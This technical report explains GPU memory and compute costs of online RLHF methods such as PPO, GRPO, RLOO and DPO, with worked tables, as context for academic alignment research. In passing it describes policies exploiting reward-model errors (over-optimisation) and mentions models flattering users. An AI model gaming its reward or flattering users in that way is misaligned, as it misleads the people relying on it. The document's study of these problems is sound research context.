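# Compute and memory costs of online RLHF as a barrier to academic alignment research

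## What online RLHF does and which models it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word, from the text so far. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet, which makes it fluent but does not make it do what a user asks. RLHF is one of the main tools for teaching it to do that. Researchers also commonly study RLHF in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people intend.

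Online RLHF needs a lot of hardware because, in its original form, it uses four large models, one of which writes new answers throughout training. Methods that need less hardware learn from a fixed set of answers that people have already compared. Some argue that academics use these methods because they lack computing power, and that alignment research suffers as a result.

### The three stages

Most later work builds on a recipe from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. GPT-3 has up to 175 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

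They began with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote example answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

Next came the reward model. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, and the developers trained a second language model, with its output layer swapped for one that returns a single number, to reproduce the rankings. For each pair of answers the loss (the quantity that training makes small) is

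$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer people preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. An answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being the one a person prefers.

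The last stage is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model answers prompts that have no human labels, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Each answer is called a rollout. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and 256,000 rollouts, or about eight per prompt.

Training recipes have since become more elaborate. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models from 2026 whose developers train a set of specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into one model. These recipes still use the same loop of generating responses, scoring them and updating the model.

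### One step of online training

In online RLHF the current policy, meaning the language model in training, keeps generating fresh answers. One step of the original algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), runs as follows:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, 512 of them in InstructGPT's case.
2. The reward model reads each finished answer and returns one score.
3. The reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, reads the same answers and returns the probability it assigns to each token. The gap between its probabilities and the policy's gives a penalty for drifting.
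4. The value model reads them too and predicts, at every token, the reward still to come. (Many papers call it the critic.) Its prediction is the baseline against which the algorithm measures the actual result.
5. The algorithm updates the policy and the value model, and the next batch begins with the new policy.

Step 1 generates each answer token by token. In steps 2 to 4 the text already exists, so each model can process a whole answer in one pass.

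The goal of all this is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta k \,\right], \qquad k = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $D$ for the set of prompts, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability under the reference model. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. Averaged over the policy's own answers, $k$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of it. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02 and, in their main models, added a further term that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text.

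Much of the computation is needed because the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over answers that the current policy writes. Every update changes the policy and therefore the answers to average over, so the direct way to optimize this objective is to keep generating new answers.

### The PPO loss

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, before it was used on chatbots. Simpler algorithms in the same family make one update per batch of experience and then discard the batch. PPO makes several updates per batch, which is useful when experience is hard to collect, but repeated updates on the same data can change the policy far too much.

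The algorithm first needs to know which tokens to encourage. For the token at position $t$ it computes an advantage, in the simplest version

$$A_t = G_t - V(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the answer so far, $V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction, and $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end. As Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of his course on the subject, sets out, each token's reward is its own share of the KL penalty, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Most implementations use a smoothed advantage that mixes observed rewards with the value model's later predictions. The policy's loss is then

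$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

with $a_t$ the token itself, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the policy as it stood when it wrote the batch, and $\rho_t$ the factor by which the token's probability has changed since. The clip function holds that factor between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.1 or 0.2.

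Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, updates raise the probability until it passes 0.12. Beyond that, the minimum selects the clipped term, which is constant, so the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, updates lower the probability, and the gradient becomes zero below 0.08. If an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the token still contributes its full gradient to correct it. The value model's loss is the squared difference between $V(s_t)$ and $G_t$.

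The software stores the probabilities from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ when it generates the responses, so $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is not a fifth model and needs no second copy of the weights.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, but −0.39 without any clipping or penalty, largely because of a collapse on one task. This shows that training can fail without clipping, but their networks had two layers of 64 units, so the results can't be used to estimate how severe the failure would be in a language model. With a single update per batch, $\rho_t$ stays at 1 and clipping has no effect, so it can be left out.

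### What goes wrong without each model

Every method needs the policy, which is the model developers are trying to improve. The other three models solve particular problems, and researchers have found ways to do without each one.

Without a reward model, people would have to rate every rollout, which would take 256,000 ratings for one InstructGPT run and as many again for the next experiment. A trained reward model takes little effort to reuse, and developers freeze it during this stage so that the scoring standard stays the same.

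Only the reference model keeps the policy, during training, near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The reward model only approximates human preference, and training will find answers that score well because of its errors, a problem called over-optimisation. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They split their comparison data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained policies against one and checked them with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores.

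It is less clear whether the KL penalty is the right solution. Bai and colleagues set its weight to 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's value, and thought it "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Ouyang and colleagues found that raising the penalty to a hundred times their usual value did not restore the scores their model had lost on public benchmarks, and significantly reduced the reward. According to Lambert, many projects that train models to reason now omit the penalty, which also removes the need for a reference model.

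Without the value model, or some other baseline, learning gets noisy. If every answer to an easy prompt scores between 8 and 9, an algorithm with no baseline reinforces all of them. Adding a baseline of 8.5 makes it encourage the better half and discourage the rest. A plain average of scores can serve as the baseline, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an online algorithm now popular for reasoning, uses the average over several answers to the same prompt. The drawback of such averages is that every token in an answer gets the same credit or blame.

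A value model gives each token its own credit, but it takes extra work to train. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that it estimates the return under the current policy, so it has to be retrained as the policy changes, while the reward model can stay as it is. The value model also needs sensible initial weights, and *OpenRLHF* (2024), the paper on the open-source training library of that name, recommends using the reward model's.

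### Online and on-policy

Training is online if the run generates new answers and offline if it doesn't. This distinction is easy to confuse with on-policy versus off-policy, which describes whether the current policy wrote the answers it learns from.

PPO is online and, in theory, on-policy, but in practice some of its training data is slightly off-policy. InstructGPT's training split each batch of 512 rollouts into eight parts and updated the policy on each, so from the second part onward the policy was learning from text generated by a slightly older version of itself. Systems that generate text on some GPUs while training on others increase this lag. Lambert thinks nearly on-policy data has proved good enough.

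Offline methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known, are off-policy by default because the answers may come from any model or from people. But a researcher can have the starting policy write the answers and collect preferences on them before training. That run is still offline because it generates no new answers during training, and its data is on-policy until the first update. A result showing that on-policy data helps therefore does not necessarily favour online training.

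Bai and colleagues used "iterated online" RLHF to mean collecting new human comparisons about once a week and retraining both the reward model and the policy. They noted that this was not the usual sense. Online RLHF in the usual sense needs fresh answers but can run from start to finish on one fixed reward model.

### RLHF and RLVR

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running unit tests on code. A program mostly cannot check whether a reply is honest or tactful, or whether it is right to refuse a request, so RLHF still needs a learned model of human judgement for these qualities.

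Online RLHF and RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) use hardware in similar ways. In both, the policy generates answers, something assigns a reward, and an update follows. Besta and colleagues note that software first named after RLHF, such as OpenRLHF, is now also used for reasoning training, so alignment researchers benefit from engineering that others did for mathematics and code. Compute and memory figures transfer less well between the two, because an RLVR run has no reward model to hold in memory, but its answers can run to 10,000 or even 100,000 tokens, compared with the 1,000-token limit that Ouyang and colleagues set for InstructGPT.

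### GPUs and their memory

Nearly all of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. Each GPU has its own memory, which limits how much of a training job it can hold. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes before any training starts. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes. When a job needs more, engineers split it across several GPUs, which then spend part of their time exchanging data.

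Memory bandwidth is how fast numbers move from memory to the arithmetic units. On an H100 it is a little over 3 terabytes per second, so reading those 14 gigabytes once takes about 4 milliseconds. Generation repeats this read for every new token, however little arithmetic the token requires. Researchers usually measure their total GPU use in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.

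### The claim in four premises

The claim that scarce compute holds back academic alignment research rests on four premises:

1. Online training costs much more than offline training.
2. Academic researchers lack that much compute.
3. They choose offline methods for that reason.
4. The choice changes what researchers learn about alignment.

InstructGPT offers an early figure for compute. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day) and 60 for the reinforcement learning run, about twelve times as much. The comparison is rough because supervised fine-tuning is not DPO, and the larger figure includes eight pretraining examples for every rollout. The reinforcement learning run also used 6-billion-parameter reward and value models, partly to save compute, so four full-sized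 models would have needed more. OpenAI could fairly call the compute for alignment modest next to the 3,640 petaflop/s-days spent pretraining GPT-3, but that comparison doesn't help a university group that downloads its base model for free.

The third premise, about motive, could fail even if the first two hold. As Lambert says, DPO is far simpler to get working, while reinforcement learning requires a much larger investment in infrastructure. Someone with plenty of GPUs but only one semester might choose DPO for that reason.

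Besta and colleagues state that DPO cannot directly explore behaviour outside its fixed set of answers. This limits alignment research most when the behaviour being studied, such as exploiting a flaw in the reward model, develops through the policy's own trial and error.

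## How much GPU memory the four models take

A model in training takes about eight times as much memory as the same model frozen, because the training software stores several extra numbers for every parameter. PPO trains two of its four models, the policy and the value model, and those two account for most of the memory.

### Bytes per parameter

At each training step the software computes a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the loss. Most language-model training then uses the Adam algorithm, or its close variant AdamW, to turn gradients into updates. For a parameter $w$ with gradient $g$, and leaving aside a correction for the first few steps, Adam computes

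$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\delta}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are constants just below 1, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The running average $m$ smooths out noise in the gradient, and $v$ shortens the steps of parameters whose gradients are large. Both averages, known as moments, have to stay in memory from one step to the next.

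Mixed-precision training adds to the total by keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights alongside the 16-bit copy. Most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each and which GPUs process quickly, but they are too coarse for small updates. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, a weight near 0.02 can only change in steps of about 0.0001. Reinforcement learning on language models often uses a learning rate of about one millionth, and an Adam step is roughly as large as the learning rate, so rounding would erase the update. Adam therefore updates the 32-bit copy, which the software rounds to 16 bits for the next pass through the model.

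Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up the bytes for each trained parameter:

- 2 for the 16-bit weight
- 2 for the 16-bit gradient
- 4 for the 32-bit master copy
- 4 for $m$
- 4 for $v$

In total, training takes 16 bytes per parameter. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, takes 3 GB as weights and at least 24 GB in training. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte count. A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter.

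### A 7-billion-parameter example

Suppose all four models have 7 billion parameters. In gigabytes, PPO then needs:

| Model | Weights | Gradients | Master copy | Moments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 14 | 14 | 28 | 56 | 112 |
| Value model (trained) | 14 | 14 | 28 | 56 | 112 |
| Reference model (frozen) | 14 | – | – | – | 14 |
| Reward model (frozen) | 14 | – | – | – | 14 |
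| All four | 56 | 28 | 56 | 112 | 252 |

The optimiser state (the master copies and moments) takes 168 GB, two thirds of the total. The four sets of weights alone would take 56 GB and fit on one 80 GB GPU, but training two of the models raises the minimum to four GPUs, even before the policy generates any tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning of the same model takes 112 GB. DPO adds a frozen reference model and takes 126 GB, half of PPO's total. The value model accounts for most of the gap between PPO and DPO. GRPO has no value model and takes 140 GB, 44% less than PPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, likewise puts the saving from dropping the value model at "close to half".

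Tests of ordinary fine-tuning are consistent with the 16-byte rule. In *FORGE* (2026), a paper on memory-efficient training, standard AdamW ran out of memory with an 8-billion-parameter model on an 80 GB GPU and with a 14-billion-parameter model on a 180 GB GPU, even with one sequence per batch. Under the rule, the two models would need about 131 GB and 237 GB.

### Other model sizes

A trained model and a frozen one of the same size together take 18 bytes per parameter. If the policy and reference model have $P$ billion parameters each, and the value and reward models $Q$ billion each, PPO needs

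$$18P + 18Q \ \text{GB}$$

DPO needs $18P$, so the difference depends only on $Q$. The table gives totals in gigabytes, first with four models of equal size and then with reward and value models of 1 billion parameters.

| Policy size | Fine-tuning | DPO | PPO, four equal models | PPO, 1B reward and value models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16 | 18 | 36 | 36 |
| 7 billion | 112 | 126 | 252 | 144 |
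| 32 billion | 512 | 576 | 1,152 | 594 |
| 70 billion | 1,120 | 1,260 | 2,520 | 1,278 |

If all four models are the same size, a 70-billion-parameter policy needs at least 32 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. With the small reward and value models, it needs 16, the same number as DPO. Reward and value models of 7 billion parameters each would bring the total memory to 1,386 GB, only 10% more than DPO.

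By this count, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward and value models reduced its total memory from 6,300 GB to about 3,260 GB. This may reduce quality somewhat, since a smaller reward model may score answers less accurately. A researcher who starts the value model from the reward model's weights has to shrink both.

### Activations, logits and the extra copy of the policy

The sum so far covers what stays in memory throughout the run. Each step also needs working memory, which depends on how much text the models process at once.

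To compute gradients, the software saves the intermediate outputs of every layer, known as activations. Rajbhandari and colleagues put these at about 60 GB for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens each, more than twice the model's 24 GB of training state. Most projects now use gradient checkpointing, which saves only some activations and recomputes the others when needed. In the GPT-2 example, this reduces activations to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation. *RAST* (2025), a paper on reasoning training, estimates that GRPO with checkpointing uses 12 to 25 GB per GPU for activations, plus 5 to 8 GB for gradients, communication buffers and other temporary data.

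Frozen models need much less working memory because they can reuse the same buffer from layer to layer, as Besta and colleagues explain, so the amount doesn't grow with the number of layers. PPO trains two models, and each needs its own activations, although software that updates them one after the other needs room for only one set at a time. DPO has a similar problem because each training example contains two answers. The standard implementation holds the activations for both until it has computed the gradients, according to *TeleBoost* (2026), a paper on video generation that uses DPO.

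When answers are long, working memory can exceed everything else. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) estimates that GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model with a context of 128,000 tokens needs 453 GiB in total, of which the policy's training state takes 69 GiB. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.) The estimate excludes the reference model and the generation software.

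The model's output also takes up memory, because at every position the model returns a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) calculates that the logits for 8,192 tokens of text and a vocabulary of 128,000 take 4.19 GB in 32-bit numbers. A batch of 64 answers of 1,024 tokens each is eight times as much text, so its logits would take about 34 GB. Software can avoid this by processing the text in chunks. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) does this in a system that generates and trains on the same GPUs, with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens.

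Online training usually needs another copy of the policy. Training libraries are slow at generating text, so most projects generate it with a separate program such as vLLM, which keeps its own 16-bit weights. That adds 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Some systems load this copy only while generating, but *HetRL* (2025), a paper on training across mixed hardware, notes that systems which generate and train at the same time have to keep both. *ARS-VLM* (2026) describes a GRPO run on eight A100 GPUs, in which four host generation engines and the other four train an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model. Each training GPU holds about 63 GB before any activations.

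Yang and colleagues consider an 8-billion-parameter policy on four RTX 4090s, consumer graphics cards with 24 GiB of memory each. Split evenly, the policy's training state takes 30.5 GiB per card, and the generation engine's weights raise the total to 38.1 GiB. The policy does not fit, even in a GRPO run that has no value model and takes its rewards from a program.

### The KV cache

While generating, a model needs information about all the earlier tokens at every new one. Each attention layer, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, turns every token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. (This value has nothing to do with the value model.) Storing them in a KV cache saves the model from reprocessing the whole text for each new token. Per token, the cache takes

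$$2 \times L \times n_{\text{kv}} \times d_{\text{head}} \times b \ \text{bytes}$$

where the 2 stands for key and value, $L$ is the number of layers, $n_{\text{kv}}$ the number of key-value heads (parallel units within a layer), $d_{\text{head}}$ the length of each head's list, and $b$ the bytes per number.

In full attention, every head has its own keys and values, and $n_{\text{kv}} \times d_{\text{head}}$ equals the model's width. A typical 7-billion-parameter model of this kind has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. With 16-bit numbers, its cache takes 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 524,288 bytes, or about 0.5 MB, per token. If the policy writes 64 answers of 1,024 tokens at once, the cache grows to about 34 GB, more than twice the size of the policy's weights. The prompts add to this total. *vToken* (2026), a paper on managing these caches, reports that a 13-billion-parameter model with 40 layers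 and a width of 5,120 needs about 0.8 MB per token, so a single text of 32,000 tokens takes over 25 GB.

Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by letting several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B also has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, but its 32 attention heads share 8 sets. This cuts the cache to a quarter, about 0.13 MB per token, so the 64 answers take under 9 GB. If they are long reasoning answers of 10,000 tokens each, they need 84 GB.

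A project with too little memory can either generate fewer answers at a time, which takes longer, or waste less of the cache. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), the paper that introduced vLLM, found that earlier systems used only 20.4% to 38.2% of their cache memory for actual tokens. vLLM wastes less by assigning memory in small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, as an answer grows.

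A project that alternates between generating and training can empty the cache before it trains, so the cache and the activations don't have to occupy memory at the same time. Peak memory use is then the amount needed by the more memory-intensive phase.

### Fragmentation

A run can fail for lack of memory while some is still free. PyTorch, the library that most researchers use, reserves blocks of GPU memory and keeps them for reuse once their data is no longer needed. This works well if later requests are similar in size. RLHF alternates between generating, scoring and training, which need blocks of different sizes, so free memory ends up in gaps too small to use. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw extreme cases in which training very large models failed with over 30% of memory still available.

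Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Alleviating Memory Consumption in RLHF for LLMs*, measured how much memory PPO loses this way. They tested two open-source libraries from 2023, DeepSpeed-Chat and ColossalChat, mainly on four RTX 3090 cards with 24 GB each. The policy and reference models had 1.3 billion parameters each, and the value and reward models had 350 million each. They repeated some tests on A100s with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their settings included LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full model, so their memory totals are far lower than the 16-byte rule gives.

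The table shows some of the results, in gigabytes. The last column gives the peak when the software calls PyTorch's `empty_cache()` between phases to release unused memory blocks.

| Run | Peak memory reserved | Lost to fragmentation | Peak with blocks released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, no memory-saving methods | 18.8 | 0.2 | 19.4 |
| 1.3B, training state split across GPUs | 17.3 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
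| 1.3B, all memory-saving methods | 11.8 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| 7B, no memory-saving methods | 56.2 | 8.8 | 44.9 |
| 7B, training state split across GPUs | 60.5 | 13.4 | 54.5 |

Fragmentation was worst with memory-saving methods turned on, and in the 7-billion-parameter run it wasted more memory than splitting the training state saved. Zhou and colleagues say the 6.2 GB lost to fragmentation raised memory use by 46%. The effect appears larger in the table, where 6.2 GB is more than half of the 11.8 GB reserved and releasing the blocks halved peak memory use.

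Most of the fragmentation came from generating and scoring. Training on answers collected in advance caused less fragmentation, which suggests that offline methods are less prone to it. Where releasing the blocks helped, it cut memory use by 25% on average and made the runs about 2% slower.

These measurements describe software that is now several years old. PyTorch has since added an option, expandable segments, that assigns physical memory to a block only as the block grows. It reduces fragmentation but doesn't eliminate it, and it can slow a program down, according to *Xema* (2026), a paper on image and video generation. Memory-saving methods can still increase fragmentation. In *STAlloc* (2025), a study of large-model training, an ordinary GPT-2 run used 90% of its reserved memory, but only about 60% when the software recomputed activations to save space. Releasing unused blocks also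 still helps. In *ScaleRLT* (2026), a GRPO project lowered its peak memory by doing so before each generation and training phase, though the time per update rose from 70.5 to 72.2 seconds.

### Measurements from 2026

The simple sum can be checked against recent measurements, although these come from GRPO runs, which have no value model. *HiLoRe* (2026) reports peak memory use of 59.4 GiB (63.7 GB) when updating all the weights of a 3.2-billion-parameter policy on one A100. The software stored weights, gradients and both optimizer moments in 32 bits, which also takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 51.4 GB in total. The remaining 12 GB, about a fifth of the peak, held activations and other working memory for batches of 8,192 tokens.

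A whole run needs considerably more memory than the update alone. *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of around 100 GB for a 3-billion-parameter policy with answers of up to 1,024 tokens, and around 370 GB for a 7-billion-parameter policy with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. The policies' training state should take about 49 GB and 122 GB, so the peaks are about two and three times as high, respectively. Part of the difference may be optional, because engines such as vLLM reserve a preset share of each GPU for the KV cache whether or not they need all of it. Still, anyone who buys or borrows GPUs based on the simple sum will probably run out of memory.

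### Why published figures differ

Published memory totals for the same model can differ by more than a factor of two because authors count different things. The table shows totals for PPO with four 7-billion-parameter models under several counting conventions.

| Bytes per trained parameter | What the count includes | Fine-tuning (GB) | PPO (GB) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | As for 16, but with 32-bit gradients | 126 | 280 | 2.22 |
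| 16 | 16-bit weights and gradients, 32-bit master copy and moments | 112 | 252 | 2.25 |
| 12 | No master copy | 84 | 196 | 2.33 |
| 8 | No master copy, 16-bit moments | 56 | 140 | 2.50 |
| 6 | As for 8, but without gradients | 42 | 112 | 2.67 |

*ARS-VLM* uses the 18-byte version, and *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* uses 12 bytes. Some online guides to RLHF count 6 bytes and get 112 GB for the whole PPO run, which is what the 16-byte rule gives for fine-tuning alone. *M+Adam* (2026), a paper on low-precision training, lists a version of AdamW that trains with 16-bit weights and moments by rounding updates up or down at random, so that small changes are not lost on average. Even that version needs 8 bytes once the gradient is included, so 6 is too low for ordinary training.

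The ratio between PPO and fine-tuning changes much less. For four equal models and $b$ bytes per trained parameter it is

$$\frac{2b + 4}{b} = 2 + \frac{4}{b}$$

*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives a higher figure, with standard PPO needing over three times the memory of supervised fine-tuning. The paper introduced Hydra-RLHF, a way of sharing one model among the four roles. Its experiments used eight A100s and split only the optimiser state among them, so each GPU held a full copy of the weights and gradients. That makes $b$ equal to 2 + 2 + 12/8 = 5.5 bytes on each GPU, and the ratio of PPO memory to fine-tuning memory 2.7. The same arithmetic gives 105 GB per GPU for four 7-billion-parameter models, close to the paper's 112 GB.

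The models' permanent memory cannot raise the ratio above three in such a set-up, because every GPU holds all the weights and gradients, which keeps $b$ at 4 or more. The rest of their "over 3x" must come from working memory. They put activations at 101 GB of the 220 GB total per GPU, but their table of memory use has no row for fine-tuning, so the exact ratio is hard to check. The PPO figures are also estimates. Full PPO did not fit on their 80 GB GPUs, so they measured a 1.3-billion-parameter model and scaled up the result.

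The 220 GB figure is for each of eight GPUs, so it is not comparable with the 252 GB total in the worked example. Also splitting the weights and gradients across the GPUs avoids the duplicate copies and returns the ratio for permanent memory to 2.25.

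## How the memory bill has been cut

PPO with four 7-billion-parameter models needs 252 GB of GPU memory before processing any tokens. Engineers can remove some of the models, make the rest share weights, and keep part of the data on other GPUs or in ordinary computer memory. Together these methods can reduce the permanent part of the total to about 5 GB, but they slow training, reduce accuracy or limit what a researcher can study.

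### Removing the value model

The value model takes 112 GB, as much as the policy, and all it supplies is a baseline. GRPO gets its baseline from several answers to the same prompt instead. For $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, give the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \delta}$$

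where std is the standard deviation and $\delta$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in the answer gets this same advantage, and the rest of the algorithm follows PPO's clipped loss.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt and the reward model scores them 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the advantages are −1.00, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Scores ten times closer together, at 0.67, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.75, would give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore turn small errors in a reward model into full-sized updates. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, explain that the division gives too much weight to questions the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

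REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, multiplies the gradient of an answer's log-probability by its advantage, with no clipping. Its leave-one-out version, RLOO, calculates the advantage by subtracting a baseline, the average score of the other answers, from the answer's own score. In the example, the best answer has a baseline of 0.53 and an advantage of +0.67, and the other three have advantages of −0.40, −0.13 and −0.13. RLOO and GRPO need the same permanent memory, 140 GB with a reference model and a reward model.

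In return, the policy has to generate several answers to each prompt. If they all get the same score, which is common when a program marks answers only as right or wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. In *PS-PPO*, Hwang and Kim (2026) varied the number of answers per prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model, using their own GRPO-like method. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 34.2% with two answers to 36.3% with four, 37.9% with eight and 38.5% with sixteen. Each update took 1.14 seconds with two answers and 2.24 seconds with sixteen, excluding generation time.

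Researchers can sample more answers per prompt without increasing the total number of rollouts, but each batch then covers fewer prompts, for instance 64 prompts with eight answers each instead of 512 with one. Memory also limits the number of answers per prompt. Schoeninger (2025), in *GRPO VRAM Requirements For the GPU Poor*, used four and reports that *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, used 64. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) reports using eight so that the run would fit on a single 48 GB A40.

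### Removing the reference and reward models

Leaving out the KL penalty removes the reference model, which reduces GRPO's memory use by only a tenth, from 140 GB to 126 GB. Kazakov and Javat trained without the penalty, as did Yin and colleagues. Both groups used a program to check answers to maths problems, which leaves the policy less to exploit than a learned reward model would. A project that uses a learned reward model has more reason to keep the penalty.

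Replacing the reward model with a program saves another 14 GB. The table shows the permanent memory for 7-billion-parameter models in gigabytes.

| Method | Policy | Value model | Reference model | Reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 112 | 112 | 14 | 14 | 252 |
| GRPO or RLOO | 112 | – | 14 | 14 | 140 |
| The same without a KL penalty | 112 | – | – | 14 | 126 |
| The same with a program as reward | 112 | – | – | – | 112 |
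| DPO, for comparison | 112 | – | 14 | – | 126 |

Online RLHF without a value model or a KL penalty needs the same permanent memory as DPO. The remaining memory gap comes from generation, which adds a KV cache and usually a second copy of the policy.

Using a program as the reward also changes the research question from human preferences to tasks with checkable answers. A researcher studying why models flatter users cannot give up the reward model to save 14 GB. A smaller reward model is a better option for such work. In one experiment, Hwang and Kim trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to be a helpful assistant using a 2-billion-parameter reward model, which takes about 4 GB.

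### Training the value model once and freezing it

Most of the memory a value model needs is for training it. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested training the value model in advance, freezing it, and using it as both the reward and the baseline, a method they call Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO). At 7 billion parameters, RFPO would need 126 GB, compared with 224 GB for PPO with a program as the reward and no reference model.

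They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3-4B, on maths problems. They first ran ordinary PPO for 800 steps, with a program checking the answers. By then the value model could predict whether a finished answer was correct, so they froze it and continued training the policy against its predictions. For comparison, they also continued ordinary PPO from the same starting point. Both runs used eight A100s.

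| Measurement | PPO | RFPO |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step (seconds) | 582 | 421 |
| of which generation | 181 | 176 |
| of which value-model update | 151 | – |
| Peak reserved memory per GPU (GB) | 32.4 | 23.0 |
| GPU-hours for 300 steps | 388 | 281 |
| Average accuracy on four benchmarks after 300 steps | 41.8% | 41.1% |

The memory saving of 9.4 GB per GPU is close to what the 16-byte rule predicts. Freezing 4 billion parameters saves 14 bytes per parameter, or 7 GB per GPU across eight GPUs, and Li and colleagues attribute the other 2.4 GB to activations. The starting policy was already 40.0% accurate, so even ordinary PPO gained only 1.8 points, which is too little to show reliably that the two methods are equally good.

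Training the value model took 901 GPU-hours. Each 300-step run then saves 107 GPU-hours, so it would take more than eight runs to make up for the training. This estimate is somewhat high, because the same 901 GPU-hours also produced the starting policy. A group could save compute overall if it plans many experiments from one starting point, but not if it plans only one or two.

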